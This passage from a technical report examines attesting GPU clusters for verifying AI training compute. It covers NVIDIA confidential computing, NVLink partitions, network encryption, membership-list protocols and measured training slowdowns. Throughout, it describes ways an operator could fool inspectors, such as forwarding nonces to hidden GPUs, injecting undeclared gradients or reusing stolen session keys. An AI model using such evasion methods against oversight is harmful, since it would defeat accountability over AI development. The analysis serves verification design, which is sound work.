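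NVIDIA reports that the racks are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, so outside engineers can now test these claims. Yin and Wang's measurements go only as far as the previous generation and a single server with eight GPUs.

A verifier would need to know whether the rack produces one signed statement or a report from every chip, whether the switches sign anything, and whether the fabric manager is inside the security domain. NVIDIA's product page does not specify any of this. StorageReview also describes ASTRA, a part of the platform that provides a single control point for setting up and isolating large AI systems. Whoever runs that control point may be able to decide which machines can work together, so a verifier would want evidence about it too.

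### Collecting the evidence from one machine

A complete set of evidence from a Hopper server consists of 13 reports: one from the CPU, eight from the GPUs and four from the switches. The exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to software inside the confidential VM.
2. That software asks the CPU, every GPU and every switch for a report containing the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the certificates, signature and measurements of each report, as it would for a single GPU.
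4. It compares the reports with each other to see whether they come from the same machine.
5. It combines the results into one verdict, which is negative if any chip fails.

NVIDIA supplies a program called the PPCIE Verifier for Hopper servers, and NVIDIA's online attestation service can check a GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. Other companies build on that service. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Fortanix was using it to attest CPUs and GPUs together.

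These products are usually meant to protect a secret. As NVIDIA describes the process, a customer's model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds, when a program called a key broker releases the decryption key to the protected machine. If attestation fails, the machine does not get the key and cannot decrypt the model. In an inspection, the operator already has the model and the training data, so a failed check would not stop the run unless a law or agreement required the operator to stop.

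An inspector who wants to follow a run for two months also has to repeat attestation during the run, while a customer who has released a key may have little reason to check again. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single event at start-up, although its release notes recommend repeating it regularly.

The comparison in step 4 is the hardest part. A shared nonce proves that all the reports are fresh, but not that the chips are in the same machine. An operator could forward the nonce to a GPU in another building and include its report with the others, and every signature would be valid. The operator could then use that GPU for an undeclared run while the verifier believed it was working for the attested VM.

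The best protection against this is the key exchange that the driver carries out with each GPU in the VM. After an exchange, only that GPU can decrypt the work the driver sends it. If the driver confirms that the same GPU signed the report, the report must come from a GPU that the VM controls.

The CPU can then sign for the whole group. Intel's and AMD's CPU reports both have a small field that software inside the VM can fill in. If the software puts a hash of all the GPU and switch reports in this field, the CPU's signature covers the full set, and nobody can later swap one report for another.

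Both methods depend on trustworthy software inside the VM. The developer who loaded a modified driver found that the GPU did not detect it, and such a driver could accept a report from any GPU. The CPU's measurements must therefore cover the driver and the program that collects the reports. If the operator can load either one after start-up without leaving a record, the verifier has no proof that the 13 reports belong together, even though each is genuine.

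A verifier can use the switches to check that the GPUs are in the same server. NVIDIA's attestation result for each GPU can include a list of the switches that GPU connects to. In a Hopper server, all eight GPUs should list the same four switches, and the four switch reports should come from those switches. A GPU from another server would list different switches.

These attestations do not prove where a machine is. For questions about compute, knowing that one confidential VM controls all the chips is usually enough, because that VM can then record what they do.

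NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300 NVL72 rack list 72 GPUs in one NVLink domain, support for "multi-node deployment", and a service that lets GPUs in different nodes share memory. A node is a separate computer with its own operating system. If each node produces its own evidence, the verifier has the additional step of matching several sets of reports to one rack before it can combine racks into a cluster.

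### Tests on an eight-GPU server

Yin and Wang tested the Blackwell mode on a B300 server with eight GPUs, two NVSwitch chips and Intel CPUs. The fabric manager offered 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with a single GPU. An operator therefore cannot give a VM three GPUs or an arbitrary pair. Setting up a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

| Confidential VMs | What worked | What they did not test |
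|---|---|---|
| One with two GPUs | Direct access in both directions, at 510 gigabytes per second, with NVLink encryption on | Group operations such as averaging gradients |
| Two with two GPUs each, at the same time | Each VM saw only its own two GPUs, with healthy connections | Group operations |
| One with four GPUs | Healthy connections among all four | Any program running on the GPUs |
| Two with four GPUs each, at the same time | Both VMs started, and their GPUs passed attestation | Any program running on the GPUs |
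| One with eight GPUs | The expected layout of connections | Any program running on the GPUs |

The speed of 510 gigabytes per second is about 45 times the rate a single program could reach between the VM and a GPU on the same server. Data on NVLink goes directly from one GPU to another, so it avoids the bounce buffers that slow traffic between the CPU and a GPU.

Problems in the surrounding software prevented the larger tests. A fault in the tools for running packaged programs blocked the four-GPU workload. On the eight-GPU partition, the fabric manager kept out-of-date information in memory, and the researchers had to return the server before they could run anything. NVIDIA lists the eight-GPU partition as supported, and the forum user's report suggests it works on the older B200.

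These results show that a confidential VM can use NVLink at high speed, but Yin and Wang took each measurement only once. They also have no matching figure with encryption off, so how much encryption slows NVLink remains unknown. They did not test NCCL, NVIDIA's library for operations that involve a group of GPUs. A training run depends on these operations at every step, so the published tests leave out the traffic that matters most for training.

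Yin and Wang tested isolation by observing which GPUs each VM could see. They do not describe any attempt to break through from one VM to the other, so the test shows that the partitions work in normal use, but not how well they would resist an attacker.

Good isolation limits what an inspector can learn from one VM. Each of the two VMs saw exactly two GPUs and could not have reported what the other six were doing. An operator could present valid evidence from one VM while a second VM in the same server worked on the same model and exchanged gradients with the first over the ordinary network. This cannot happen within a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode, because one VM owns all the GPUs and switches.

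### The fabric manager outside the evidence

Yin and Wang identify a more basic weakness in the Blackwell mode. A confidential VM cannot verify which fabric manager set up its partition or how the operator configured it. It also cannot verify the routing tables in the switches, which determine where NVLink traffic can go. The VM has to trust the host for all of this.

If a dishonest host sends a cloud customer's traffic to the wrong GPU, encryption should make the traffic useless to that GPU unless it has the right key. The danger therefore depends on how the GPUs get their NVLink keys, which neither Yin and Wang nor Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. If the GPUs agree on keys directly and check each other's identities, a dishonest fabric manager can interrupt the traffic but cannot read it. If the fabric manager can influence which GPUs receive a key, it might be able to add a GPU of its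 own.

An inspector has a further problem, because the operator runs the fabric manager. For the joint-run claim, the verifier needs a record of which GPUs could exchange data. Within a server, the partition is that record, but it comes from the operator's own unattested software. The VM can list the NVLink connections it sees, but it has no signed evidence that the switches provide only those connections.

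As one remedy, Yin and Wang propose moving the fabric manager into its own confidential VM, where it could supply signed evidence of its code and settings. This would work only if the switches rejected commands from any other source. On the B300 server, the host reaches the switches through separate network adapters. If an operator could still send commands through those adapters, it could change the routes after the fabric manager had passed its check.

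They also suggest signing the routing state but don't specify which component would sign it. A signature from the fabric manager would show the routes it meant to set up. A signature from the switch could show the routes actually in use, which would be much better evidence for a verifier, but the switch would need its own key and a way to measure its routing tables.

For the longer term, Yin and Wang suggest TDISP, an industry standard for connecting a device securely to a confidential VM without bounce buffers. Closing this gap would require something similar for the switches and the software that controls them. Yin and Wang describe all of these as plausible next steps and have not built any of them.

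A verifier could reduce the problem sooner by accepting only the eight-GPU partition for training runs, which would leave no spare GPUs in the server for another VM. This rule would waste very little, because a frontier training run fills its servers anyway. Yin and Wang treat whole-server assignment as wasteful because a customer who needs only two GPUs has to take eight. The fabric manager would remain unattested, but the server would have no other GPU for it to add secretly. The GB300 racks have a comparable setting, a default partition with all the available GPUs, although a verifier would still have to find out why any GPU was unavailable.

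### How faults appear

Some faults show up in the attestation results. A GPU in NVIDIA's development mode, which turns the performance counters back on, accepts work without waiting for attestation. If the verifier asks for a report, the GPU fails the check and the result identifies the mode. A fault can also stop a chip from reporting at all. An earlier version of the Hopper firmware made GPUs and switches more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus during a power cycle, and they came back only after a reboot. A missing chip cannot send a report, so a verifier cannot tell whether it hit this fault or the operator removed it.

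When the fabric manager held out-of-date partition information, Yin and Wang saw memory-mapping errors inside the VM, which gave little hint that the cause was on the host. They recommend checking the state of the fabric before starting any confidential VM. In a VM with a single B300 GPU, a start-up check looked for the NVLink fabric and stopped GPU programs from running until the researchers disabled NVLink.

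When NVLink is disabled in a VM with several GPUs, the GPUs can still communicate, but much more slowly. NCCL switches to an ordinary network connection that works in confidential mode, on which Yin and Wang measured only about 10 megabytes per second. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, each GPU sent about 31 gigabytes at every training step, which takes 0.06 seconds at 510 gigabytes per second and about 52 minutes at 10 megabytes per second. The program keeps running and every GPU may still pass attestation, so the operator would learn of the fault from the speed of the run.

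A verifier could use this difference as a test. If attested software inside the VM measures hundreds of gigabytes per second between two GPUs, they almost certainly share a scale-up fabric. A GPU in another building could not reach that speed, even if its report carried the right nonce. A slow result would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a broken link, a wrong setting or a GPU that is not where the operator claims.

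Smaller faults are easier to miss. According to the release notes for a 2025 driver, the fabric in NVIDIA's large NVLink systems can keep running at reduced bandwidth after one switch tray (a removable unit that holds switches) fails or is removed. Training would continue somewhat more slowly, but the evidence collected at start-up would no longer match the hardware. A verifier who checked only at start-up would not know that the tray was gone, or whether the operator had later replaced it with a different one.

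The same driver has two settings for moving GPUs between partitions. By default, a GPU has to reset when it moves and loses its session keys, which would alert a verifier who keeps testing them. The other setting, Trusted NVLink Partition Mode, lets GPUs move, apparently without the reset. An operator using this mode could move a GPU out of the attested group mid-run without the key loss that would alert the verifier, so the verifier would need to know which setting was in force.

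## Protecting and attesting the network between servers

The security domain in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* covers only one rack, while a frontier run can fill more than a thousand racks. The operator controls the cables and switches of the scale-out network that joins them.

An inspector has to worry about the operator changing this traffic as well as outsiders reading it. Suppose the operator has 5,000 undeclared GPUs working on their own share of every batch. If it can alter gradients on the network, it can mix the undeclared GPUs' gradients into those the attested GPUs receive. The attested GPUs would apply the combined update, and all their evidence would look normal.

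### The route of one gradient

In an ordinary cluster, the GPUs in a rack combine their gradients over NVLink, and each GPU then sends its share of the result to other racks. The network card uses GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access) to read the data straight from the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* explains that this avoids copying the data into the host's memory first. The data crosses one or more switches, and a network card in the receiving rack writes it straight into a GPU's memory.

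In confidential mode with bounce buffers, the card cannot read the GPU's protected memory or the confidential VM's private memory, so the gradient takes a longer route. The table shows this route, assuming the software in the VM adds no network encryption of its own.

| Where the gradient is | Form | Who could read it, or change it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sending GPU's protected memory | Plaintext | Only the GPU and the programs running on it |
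| PCIe link and bounce buffer | Encrypted with a key that the GPU and VM share | Nobody else |
| Sending VM's private memory | Plaintext | Software inside the VM |
| Shared memory that the network card can read | Plaintext | The host's software |
| Sending network card | Plaintext | The card's firmware |
| Cables and switches | Plaintext | Anyone who controls a switch or taps a cable |
| Receiving card and shared memory | Plaintext | The card's firmware and the other host's software |
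| Receiving VM, bounce buffer and GPU | As on the sending side, in reverse | As on the sending side |

The gradient is exposed between the first VM and the second. Network checksums catch accidental errors, but anyone who changes the data deliberately can calculate a new checksum. If the first VM encrypts the gradient before putting it in shared memory, the host, the cards and the switches handle only ciphertext. An attacker who controls them can still delay or drop it, and can see which machines exchange data and how much.

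### Direct transfers in confidential mode

GPUDirect RDMA is a standard part of large clusters. NVIDIA (2025) has published reference code for using it between Blackwell GPUs and ConnectX-8 network cards on Grace Blackwell machines. As of August 2025, however, it did not work in confidential mode. NVIDIA's release notes from that month list it among capabilities that are "incompatible" with confidential computing, rather than among features that a future release might enable.

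More recent sources give no sign of a change. In June 2026 Yin and Wang left GPUDirect and traffic between servers to future work. According to Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads*, the company's cloud offers confidential mode on servers with eight B200 or B300 GPUs, but training across several servers is still "on our roadmap" and is a hard problem for the whole industry. NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell racks in October 2026, which may have changed this, but the published details do not cover the network.

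Without direct transfers, gradients have to go through the CPU, which is much slower. Suppose each GPU sends 25 GB to other racks at every training step, over a link of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Yin and Wang measured 11.26 GB/s for encrypted transfers from the CPU to a B300 GPU, compared with 55.48 GB/s with confidential mode off. The two routes take:

- direct transfer: 25 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 0.5 s
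- through the encrypted CPU-to-GPU path: 25 GB ÷ 11.26 GB/s ≈ 2.2 s

Transfers out of the GPU were slightly faster, at 12.08 GB/s. In the usual averaging method, each GPU receives about as much as it sends, so the slower direction limits the overall speed. Newer network cards widen the gap between the direct path and the CPU path. At 800 gigabits per second, the direct transfer would take 0.25 seconds, while the CPU path would still take 2.2 seconds.

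Software can recover part of this loss. When Yin and Wang ran many processes at once, the encrypted path into a single GPU reached 34.18 GB/s, which would cut the transfer to about 0.7 seconds. But if all eight GPUs in a server each sent and received at 50 GB/s, the CPUs would have to decrypt 400 GB/s from the GPUs and encrypt 400 GB/s to them, then do the same work again for the network.

### Where to encrypt

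**Software inside the confidential VM** can encrypt gradients on today's hardware. Each VM creates a public and a private key and puts a hash of the public key in the software-writable field of the CPU's report. Other VMs can then check that the key belongs to an attested VM before they agree on a session key with it. The network cards and switches don't need to be trustworthy. Encryption adds work for the CPU, on top of the slow path to the GPU.

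The software also has to refuse connections from unattested machines, so the CPU's measurements must cover it too.

**The network card** can encrypt much faster. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) describes a card that encrypts traffic at its full speed of 800 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's datasheet for the newer ConnectX-9 lists hardware support for the encryption protocols IPsec, TLS and PSP. All three use AES-GCM, a standard cipher that hides the data and lets the receiver detect any change.

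Encryption in the network card protects data crossing the cables and switches, but the card has to receive that data as plaintext. In the current confidential mode, the VM would have to leave the gradient unencrypted in shared memory, where the host could change it before the card encrypted it. If the operator loads the encryption keys, it can also load them into a card on an undeclared machine.

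**A trusted device path** would close the gap between the VM and the card. It relies on two standards for PCIe. *Integrity and Data Encryption* (IDE) makes the hardware at both ends of a PCIe link encrypt everything that crosses it, so a probe on the circuit board picks up only ciphertext, and the receiver detects any change. IDE does not tell the VM whether the device at the other end deserves its trust. That is the job of the *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol* (TDISP), where TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a protected area such as a confidential VM. For a network card, it would work roughly like this:

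1. The VM asks the card to lock its configuration, so that the host can no longer change it unnoticed.
2. The VM obtains the card's certificates, its measurements and a report on the locked configuration, and checks them.
3. If it is satisfied, the VM accepts the card, which moves from the locked state to the running state.
4. The CPU then lets the card read and write the VM's private memory directly, over the link that IDE encrypts.

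According to AMD, which helped develop TDISP, the standard also requires devices to keep a VM's data separate from the host's software. With both the GPU and the card on trusted paths, a gradient could go from the GPU to the VM's memory and on to the card without bounce buffers. The card could then encrypt it for the network at full speed. For a direct transfer, the GPU would also have to give the card access to its protected memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP only between a GPU and a confidential VM.

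Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the device must be able to pass IDE traffic through. In GB300 machines that switch is inside the network card, according to Burstein, so the card affects the GPU's protected path even when no data is going to the network.

Software support is incomplete. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), a set of Linux kernel changes proposed in February for AMD processors, divides the work into four phases: link encryption, locking and accepting devices, access to private memory, and device attestation. These changes belong to the second phase. An earlier set, *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, provided the first phase for AMD and only a skeleton of TDISP. In March, Xu (2026) proposed link encryption for Intel processors in a set also titled *PCI/TSM*, and called the target of Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". The equivalent work for Arm's confidential VMs, *coco/TSM*,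 was still a request for comments.

In June 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) still described the trusted device path as waiting for support in software such as the Linux kernel. But companies do not always wait for the official kernel. According to its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA already relied on a modified version for Intel's confidential VMs, and a large cloud company could do the same for TDISP.

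### What network cards can sign

If the network card handles plaintext or holds the keys, a verifier has to attest it as well. NVIDIA's cards support this through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for requesting a device's certificates and signed measurements. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards and the BlueField-3. The BlueField-3 is a *data processing unit* (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system.

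The same list includes the NVLink 6 switch used in Vera Rubin racks, so the switches in those racks can sign reports. NVIDIA does not explain how a customer would combine these reports with the rack's other evidence.

NVIDIA also lists everything in a ConnectX-8 report, which has about 20 entries, not counting reserved fields. These include hashes of the firmware, the hardware configuration and several groups of settings. One entry shows whether anyone has used a debugging token on the card since its last reset. Its reference value is all zeros, so a verifier would detect that someone had opened the card for debugging, even if the debugging had ended.

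No entry in the attestation report lists the card's session keys, the machines it exchanges data with, or the amount of data it sends. The report could still provide indirect evidence of the card's role in the cluster. If the card's firmware accepted keys only from an approved source, a verifier who recognised the firmware's hash would know that the card could exchange data only with approved machines. NVIDIA does not describe firmware that restricts keys in this way.

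TDISP requires a card to support encrypted SPDM sessions as well as produce a signed report, because TDISP commands travel inside those sessions. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM*, from an earlier edition of the documentation, support for these sessions is available on request.

A DPU takes more work to attest because it runs more software. NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs have two roots of trust. One is inside the DPU and stores measurements of its processor and network hardware. The other is a separate chip that stores measurements of the small controller that manages the board.

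DPUs will become more important in Vera Rubin racks. NVIDIA says that in Astra, the control point for those racks, a BlueField-4 DPU configures the ConnectX-9 cards over dedicated connections and controls all network traffic into and out of the machine. The machine's operating system cannot see or change these settings. NVIDIA built Astra for cloud companies that rent out whole machines and do not want one customer's software to reach another's.

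Astra could help an inspector when an AI company rents its cluster, because the cloud company's DPUs would hold a record of which machines could exchange data that the AI company could not edit. If the AI company owns the data centre, it also controls the DPUs, and the record is only as reliable as the attestation supporting it. The device list in NVIDIA's newer edition still includes BlueField-3 but not BlueField-4.

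### Forming an encrypted cluster

Attested cards and encrypted links still leave open who decides which machines receive keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a protocol for this in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The protocol is part of the unbuilt design described earlier, which puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a *guarantee processor*. In the version relevant here, the guarantee processor sits on the only data route into or out of the enclosure and controls the encryption there.

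The protocol has seven steps:

1. The operator declares a directed graph of the cluster, which lists every device by its unique identifier and shows which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and makes a list of the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains those devices' public keys in one of two ways. In the version with outside approval, it asks an external governance system for permission to send to the listed devices, and can include limits on time or bandwidth. The system returns an approval certificate and the keys. In the decentralised version, the guarantee processor looks up the keys in a table stored locally.
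4. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key for AES-GCM and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of this session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends out the copies.
6. The recipients decrypt the session keys. They can also check that they have approval to communicate with each sender.
7. The recipients load the approved session keys into the hardware that decrypts their incoming data.

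Public-key encryption is slow, so the protocol uses it only to distribute session keys and protects the gradients with AES-GCM, which is much faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the data on an H100's PCIe link would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own. Encryption is therefore practical with dedicated hardware. The current confidential mode is slow because it sends everything through the CPU.

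They suggest the network card as the quickest place to add a guarantee processor, because engineers could replace or reprogram the card without redesigning the AI chip. Amazon already uses its Nitro network cards to separate customers' virtual machines from each other. But the largest cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be expensive to replace.

#### From keys to a membership list

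In the version with outside approval, the governance system gets a *membership list*, a record of the attested devices in a run and when each joined and left. A device can decrypt another's gradients only with that device's session key, and each guarantee processor needs approval before it shares its key. The approvals therefore identify every device that could have received gradients.

Suppose a GPU fails and a spare replaces it. The spare needs the session keys of the devices that will send data to it, so those devices have to request approval for a new recipient, and the governance system records the spare's identifier and the time. If the operator connected the spare without approval, it would receive only ciphertext it could not decrypt, and the run could not continue on it.

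Recording departures takes more care because the failed GPU still holds the session keys of every device that used to send to it. If someone repaired it and plugged it back in, it could read those devices' gradients again. To prevent this, the remaining devices would have to generate new session keys whenever a device left, or approvals would have to expire after a fixed time, which the optional time limits in step 3 allow.

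The list would also show connections between runs that the operator declared separate. If the operator reports two runs of 10,000 GPUs each, but the approvals let GPUs in one send data to GPUs in the other, a verifier should treat them as one run of 20,000 until the operator explains the connection.

This evidence shows which devices *could* exchange gradients. The list may include devices that held keys but did no work, which does not weaken a claim that a run stayed below a threshold. A missing device could undermine that claim. A device could be missing if a GPU had another way to send data out, such as a second network card without a guarantee processor.

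The decentralised version has no central list because nobody receives requests. A verifier would have to collect signed records from all the guarantee processors afterwards and check whether any were missing. Rival states might still prefer this version, because a central system would learn the layout of every cluster before a run started and could refuse to approve the run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the devices' manufacture publish its own copy of the table of keys, so that others can compare the copies.

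#### One key per sender

The protocol keeps the number of keys manageable by giving each sender one session key, which all its recipients share. If each of the 20,000 accelerators in the earlier example sends to 30 others, the cluster needs 20,000 session keys and 600,000 encrypted copies of them. If every accelerator may send to every other, it needs the same 20,000 keys but about 400 million copies. Using a separate key for each sender-recipient pair would require about 400 million different keys, and an accelerator would have to encrypt the same data again for each recipient.

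A shared key lets any device that can read a sender's messages also forge them, because AES-GCM uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. An attacker who breaks into one device obtains the keys of every device that sends messages to it, and can then impersonate those devices and read everything they send to anyone.

A single compromised device would be enough to hide others from the membership list. The attacker could copy the stolen keys to undeclared GPUs, which could then listen to the listed devices and send their own gradients under a listed device's name, without any new approval appearing in the record.

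Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash covering the hashes of its earlier messages. A recipient that had accepted a forged message would find that the hashes did not match. Lost packets could also cause a mismatch, so the system would have to distinguish attacks from ordinary network faults. The signatures also detect forgery only after it has happened, and they don't stop undeclared GPUs from listening.

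### Switches that add up gradients

Encryption conflicts with a common way of speeding up training. With NVIDIA's SHARP, a switch does part of the averaging by adding the gradients that GPUs send it and returning the total. Each GPU then sends its share of the gradient once, rather than roughly twice as in the usual method. In the trillion-weight example, this would cut the data each GPU sends from about 31 gigabytes to 16.

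A switch cannot add gradients encrypted with AES-GCM unless it decrypts them first. If one GPU sends 3 and another sends 5, the switch has to return 8, but adding the two ciphertexts produces a meaningless number. The cluster can either give up adding gradients in the switches or let the switches decrypt the data.

NVIDIA has taken both approaches inside its servers. According to Verma and Drean, Hopper's confidential mode treats the NVSwitch chips as trusted, while Blackwell's does not. Blackwell servers therefore turn off calculation in the switches when confidential mode is on, and the GPUs exchange encrypted gradients and do the additions themselves.

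Petrie and Aarne would let switches add gradients by making each switch a full member of the encrypted cluster, with its own guarantee processor and keys and an entry on the membership list. The switch would decrypt the incoming gradients, add them, and encrypt the result before sending it on. A verifier would have to check each switch as carefully as a GPU, because a compromised switch could add gradients from undeclared machines to every total it returned.

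Attestation for the switches between racks is hard to find. NVIDIA's lists of devices that can sign SPDM reports include the NVLink 6 switch, which works inside a rack, but none of the company's InfiniBand or Ethernet switches. Until those switches can attest to their firmware, it is safer to keep them outside the trusted group, send them only ciphertext and accept the extra traffic.

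## What the protection costs in training speed

The slow path between the CPU and the GPU matters to an operator only if it slows training. In the published tests on real confidential hardware, operators got 10% to 32% less training done per hour. Each test used a single server with eight GPUs, so the results don't cover the network between servers.

### Measurements on eight-GPU servers

Two companies published training measurements in 2026. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained two in-house models on a server with eight B200s. One model was dense and the other was a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of its weights. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two public models, one on eight H200s (Hopper GPUs) and the other on eight B300s. Both teams ran the same set-up with and without confidential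 mode.

| GPUs | Model | Type of training | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | Dense, 41 billion weights | 16-bit numbers | 11.7% |
| 8 B200s | Dense, 41 billion weights | 8-bit numbers | 19.4% |
| 8 B200s | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | Split by expert | 10.0% |
| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% |
| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B | LoRA | 32.3% |
| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% |
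| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA | 29.7% |

The table shows lost throughput, calculated from the time per step that Khan and colleagues report. With 16-bit numbers, the protection lengthened a step of the dense model by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, so the server completed 11.7% fewer steps per hour.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This reduces the calculation in each step, but the CPU still does much of the same work to organise it, so the overhead takes a larger share of the time. Full fine-tuning is the better guide to a frontier run because, like pre-training, it adjusts all the weights.

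Khan and colleagues work for Confidential.ai, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil. Both are confidential computing companies, so they have little reason to exaggerate the losses in training speed.

Differences of a few percentage points between these results mean little. Verma and Drean ran each training test once in each mode and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps. Khan and colleagues found that an earlier program could leave a GPU in a bad state that made it run slowly. One of their early tests, on another workload, showed a 16% slowdown when the true figure was 2%, so they rebooted the machine between runs. They also used a virtual machine in both modes, so an operator that normally trains without one would have to add the slowdown from the virtual machine.

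### Where the time goes

The GPU calculates about as fast in confidential mode as outside it. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 and got 0.998 of the normal speed. When they chained 96,000 multiplications without involving the CPU, the job took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. The GPU protects its memory by blocking access instead of encrypting the contents, so data that stays on the GPU needs no decryption. A test of memory access was slower, at 0.91 of normal speed.

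Most of the slowdown comes from communication. The transfer speeds given earlier imply that a single program on the B300 could copy data from the CPU to the GPU at only 0.20 of the normal speed. Yin and Wang also measured a fixed set-up time of roughly 330 microseconds per copy. At 11.26 gigabytes per second, 3.7 megabytes could be moved in that time, so a smaller copy takes longer to set up than to transfer.

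In the same tests, confidential mode slowed copies less when the program had already reserved the destination memory. These copies took 31 microseconds on average, compared with 25 outside confidential mode. The slow copies were those that reserved new memory each time, so a training program that reuses its memory could avoid much of the delay.

Confidential mode also makes the CPU program wait for a copy to finish, even if the programmer set it not to wait. Normally, the program can go on to its next task while the data moves. Issuing small copies from sixteen queues at once was no faster than using one queue.

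The CPU also has to tell the GPU what code to run. Each of these instructions is called a *kernel launch*, and a training step can contain hundreds or thousands of them. Verma and Drean found that a launch on the B300 took 26 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 7.4. Khan and colleagues measured 15.7 microseconds on a single B200, up from 3.45, and about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs in the confidential group. Verma and Drean saw a similar increase from one GPU to two, and could not explain it.

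Programmers can reduce this slowdown by recording a sequence of launches as a *CUDA graph*, which the CPU then starts with one command. Khan and colleagues tried this on a synthetic program with about 181 launches per step. Confidential mode made the program take 2.41 times as long with separate launches, but 1.04 times as long with a graph. The program imitated text generation rather than training, and neither team says whether its training tests used graphs.

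#### Traffic between GPUs

Not all the evidence fits Khan and colleagues' claim that encrypted traffic between GPUs causes the whole slowdown in training. In their test of NVLink with four GPUs, averaging data ran at 156 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 185 outside it, so an exchange took about 19% longer. Even a training step made up entirely of such exchanges would take only about 19% longer, but their 8-bit training step took 24% longer.

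The H200 results also point to another cause. Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic in confidential mode, but full fine-tuning on the H200s still lost 18% of its throughput. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added a fixed delay to every exchange between GPUs, of 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. Because the delay was almost the same with and without encryption, they suspect that it comes from bookkeeping in NVIDIA's firmware. Blackwell also loses time because its switches cannot add up gradients in confidential mode.

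The 8-bit result may be a poor guide to other 8-bit training. Khan and colleagues attribute it to communication taking up a larger share of the step, because 8-bit calculation makes the step shorter. But even without protection, their 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 13.95 seconds of their 16-bit step.

How much speed a frontier developer would lose depends on what causes the slowdown. If fixed delays cause most of it, a large pre-training run could lose less than these tests suggest, because fixed delays matter less when each step contains more calculation. If encrypted traffic is the main cause, larger batches would help much less, because they also give the GPUs more data to exchange. No published training test separates the two effects.

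Engineers have fewer tools for finding the cause of a slowdown, because confidential mode restricts performance counters and precise timing. The timing restrictions can also make programs slower, because some software times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest, and the standard timer can return negative values in confidential mode. Khan and colleagues had to switch their software to a different timer on the GPU.

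### Encryption in software and in hardware

Researchers first studied this problem before NVIDIA had released the drivers needed to train on several confidential GPUs. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own GPU encryption programs to imitate the missing feature. They checked the imitation on a single GPU against a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times differed by 1.3% on average for language models and by up to 16% for image models.

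Averaged over six models, a training step with the protection took 8.68 times as long as one without it on four GPUs, and 16 times as long on eight. For GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, a step on four GPUs took 41.6 times as long.

The main reason was the number of separate messages. In the usual averaging method, the GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it. With n GPUs, each GPU sends and receives 2(n − 1) pieces. It has to encrypt every piece it sends and decrypt every piece it receives, which makes 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations. GPT-2 XL averaged its gradients in 142 separate batches per step, so with four GPUs the total was

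4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per GPU in every step.

Lee and colleagues then combined the gradients into larger batches of about 430 megabytes instead of 44. This cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and the slowdown on four GPUs from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. GPT-2 XL was also an unfavourable case because each GPU could fit only one training example at a time, leaving little computation between exchanges. In a test on two GPUs that divided the model's weights between them, a step took 21% longer.

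Lee and colleagues encrypted the data with the GPU's ordinary processing units instead of dedicated hardware, so these figures do not describe any product that NVIDIA sells. But their finding that many small exchanges add more delay than a few large ones agrees with the fixed delays that Verma and Drean later measured.

Petrie and Aarne reached a much lower figure when they estimated the cost of dedicated encryption hardware for their proposed guarantee processor. They assumed that AES-GCM needs about 75 simple operations per byte. An H100 can move 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so encrypting all its NVLink traffic would need

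(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. By the same method, encrypting everything that moves between the GPU and its main memory would need about 11%.

The 3% is an estimate of how much hardware to add, not of how much training speed would be lost. Dedicated circuits could encrypt data while the rest of the chip keeps calculating. The estimate also leaves out set-up and waiting, which account for much of the measured loss. Similarly, when Yin and Wang turned off the CPU's widest encryption instructions, transfers slowed by only 3.4%, so a faster cipher would probably not help much.

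Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor too slow to encrypt all traffic could instead check the authenticity of randomly chosen parts of it, which would take a small fraction of the processing. These checks could reveal that someone had altered gradients in transit, but they would not stop undeclared GPUs from reading them.

### Data that moves between the CPU and the GPU

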